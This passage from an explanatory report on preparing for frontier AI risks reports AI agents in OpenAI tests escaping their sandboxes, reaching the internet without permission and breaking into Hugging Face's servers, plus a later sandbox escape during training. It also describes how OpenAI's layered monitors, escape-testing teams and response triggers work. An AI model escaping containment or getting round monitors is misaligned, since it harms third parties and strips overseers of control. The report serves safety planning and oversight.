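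The list therefore seems to have named the right capability, but OpenAI had tied too many of its safeguards to release and to misuse by people. Extending the existing monitors to internal tests would probably have helped more than adding a category. This is only weak evidence that lists work in general, because a break-in by AI agents resembles dangers that researchers had described for years. It doesn't show whether a list would catch a pathway that nobody has described.

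### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power.

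Most of the later changes apply to dangerous AI behaviour in any category. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape so that it can find weaknesses first. Each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

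The company also monitors far more of what its models do. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors now cover every test and every reinforcement learning (training by reward) run for models at least as capable as Astra. Simple detectors first look for worrying patterns, and more powerful AI reviewers examine whatever they flag. Since the detectors might miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of unflagged activity, as Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, explains. This sample serves the same purpose as a budget reserve for unlisted pathways.

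OpenAI replayed the July events with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. OpenAI says it used findings from the investigation to improve its monitoring of the behaviour seen in July, so a replay of July is probably an easier test than an unfamiliar failure would be.

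A real incident in September provides better evidence. OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, but a model in training found a different way onto the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. The sandbox had failed again, but the monitors caught the problem even though nobody had predicted the route.

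### Agreeing on responses before a crisis

OpenAI can change its own procedures, but a crisis may involve companies and agencies that have never planned together. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published a few months before the break-in, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies plan mainly to prevent disasters and have paid too little attention to how they would act together if prevention failed. The companies' triggers are also internal and divided by type of hazard. Mengesha asks who would respond if a cyberattack disabled a biological laboratory's safety systems, or if a model copied itself out of a company but could not improve itself further.

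Mengesha recommends robust decision making, which tests plans against many possible futures, as an alternative to company policies that depend on disputed forecasts. The paper doesn't apply the method to any company's policy. Mengesha's more practical point is that companies can tell one another what they would do if a disaster began, such as whom they would call and which systems they would shut down, without agreeing on how likely one is.

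Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to collect these plans. A public authority would publish scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and hold exercises. Companies might also have to deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act when they had promised to.

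Booth reports that Hugging Face, for example, told the police about the July break-in before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It made the break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. With a registry, Hugging Face might have had a contact at each major developer, and each developer might have had instructions to check its own agents whenever someone reported an unusually automated attack.

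Companies have reasons not to join. Each company pays for its own preparations, but everyone shares the benefit, and vague plans leave managers free to change their minds and bargain with regulators. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. This is an argument for precise thresholds, even imperfect ones, because others can see when someone has crossed them.

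A registry covers only the scenarios on its list, and Mengesha acknowledges that the list might be too narrow. Companies might also file plans they couldn't carry out, or come to think that filing a plan was enough. However, a response planned for one scenario can also work in others. If many of the filed plans include stopping every agent on a network within an hour, the authority has identified a capability worth testing apart from any particular scenario, and it may be useful in a crisis that isn't on the list.

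### Writing a plan that can be revised

A planner can use a list of named pathways without assuming that it is complete. She should start with broad "no regret" measures, because she can take them before the list is right. For an AI company, one such measure is monitoring every internal test. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

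Next, she attaches targeted measures to triggers. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that obliges her to act. For each trigger, she should specify what counts as evidence, who decides, what happens next and when the measure ends. For example, a rule could require the health ministry to start checking the buyers of certain equipment within 30 days if two independent laboratories find that a publicly available model can guide a beginner through a dangerous biological procedure. The checks would end after two years unless the ministry renewed them. Without an end date, a measure against a pathway that turned out to be harmless could use up money for years.

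Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends triggers of this kind for public institutions, with stricter controls or suspension starting automatically. Officials then can't argue about a threshold after it has been crossed, but false alarms do more harm. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to start earlier when it acted on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability, rather than waiting for proof.

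Some triggers could work even if planners don't specify a pathway. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would depend on general capability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, starting with proof that people could still monitor the model. Such a limit could slow down a model that was dangerous in an unknown way. But a health ministry couldn't tell from a perplexity score whether to prepare for a pandemic or a cyberattack, so a planner would still need specific triggers to release specific measures.

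The plan also needs a date for reviewing the list. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally assesses its governance framework at least once a year. Xavier suggests a review every three or six months that must cover incidents and near misses. The first message on the improvised board appeared on 12 May, and OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July. An annual review would probably have missed the whole episode, and a quarterly one might have too. A serious incident should bring the next review forward.

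At each review, the planner should consider adding any pathway that needs a measure the plan doesn't already contain. Other new pathways can share an existing entry. She should record why she removed an entry, so that later reviewers can check whether the reason still holds. People who did not write the original list should take part in the review, since those who did may overlook the same things again.

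Finally, people need a way to report events that fit no category. A form that starts with a choice between biological, chemical and cyber incidents would discourage an engineer who has only seen two programs leaving each other notes. OpenAI's governance framework describes a broad reporting plan in which staff accept information from employees, users, regulators and the press, then decide whether the law requires a report. OpenAI published the framework on 28 May 2026, the same week an agent first reached the internet without permission, but the warning still did not reach the people who needed it. A plan should therefore also name someone who must read unusual reports, look for connections between them and answer within a fixed time.

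### When a trigger comes too late

A planner who waits for a trigger will be in time only if the lead time is shorter than the warning time. The warning time is the time between the first observable sign and the harm. The lead time is the time needed to notice the sign, decide what to do and carry it out.

In the Hugging Face incident, the first warning sign came on 26 May, when an agent reached the internet without permission. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers 46 days later, on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and 54 days after the first sign. The shutdown itself took up hardly any of those 54 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, says that OpenAI can now stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. If the sign appears 30 hours before the harm, as in OpenAI's replay,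 there is plenty of time to give that order, provided that someone understands the alarm.

Measures that need new laws and equipment take much longer. Suppose a government plans to check everyone who buys machines for making synthetic DNA, but only after a test shows that a public AI model could help a beginner misuse them. Officials would need one month to confirm the result, six months to pass a law and five months to build the checking system, for a lead time of 12 months. Nobody knows how soon someone would attempt an attack, so the table shows whether the checks would be ready if the attempt came after 2, 8 or 18 months, with each treated as equally likely. All of these figures are invented.

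| Preparation before the trigger | Lead time left | 2 months' warning | 8 months' warning | 18 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Pass the law | 6 months | Too late | In time | In time |
| Pass the law and build the system | 1 month | In time | In time | In time |

Passing the law in advance raises the chance of being ready in time from one in three to two in three, and it costs little if the law takes effect only when the trigger is met. Building the system in advance as well makes success certain in this example, but the government might pay for a system it never uses. Suppose the system costs $10 million and there is a 50% chance that the trigger will ever be met. Waiting for the trigger would cost $5 million on average, so building now costs an extra $5 million on average. In return, the government gains a one-in-six chance of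 being ready for an attack when it otherwise would not have been (the 50% chance of the trigger multiplied by the one-in-three chance of a two-month warning). Building now is worthwhile if being ready would prevent more than $30 million of harm, and a pandemic would do far more damage than that.

The trigger is still useful after the government has built the system. Checking every buyer would slow down legitimate laboratories and cost money each year, and the government can avoid both until it needs the checks. A planner should therefore complete the slow steps in advance when they are cheap compared with the possible harm, and wait for the trigger before taking steps that are quick to start but expensive or disruptive to maintain.

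She can also lengthen the warning time by choosing an earlier sign. The government could act when a model helps trained biologists instead of waiting until it helps beginners. More of these alarms would be false, since some models that help experts might never help beginners. Kolt and colleagues think acting on the earlier sign is often right when harm can spread quickly, because the harm from delay multiplies while the burden of early precautions usually only adds up. If the damage doubled every week, waiting five weeks would make it 32 times as large, while five extra weeks of precautions would be only five times the burden of one week. This argument doesn't apply to slow-growing, reversible harms.

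Some pathways, such as a coup or a takeover by a deceptive system, might give no usable warning. A gradual loss of influence would produce many signs over several years, but perhaps none clear enough to make anyone act. For these pathways, the planner can't rely on a trigger to decide when to begin. If a measure would take five years to build and she doubts that she would get five years' warning, she has to decide now whether it is worth building.
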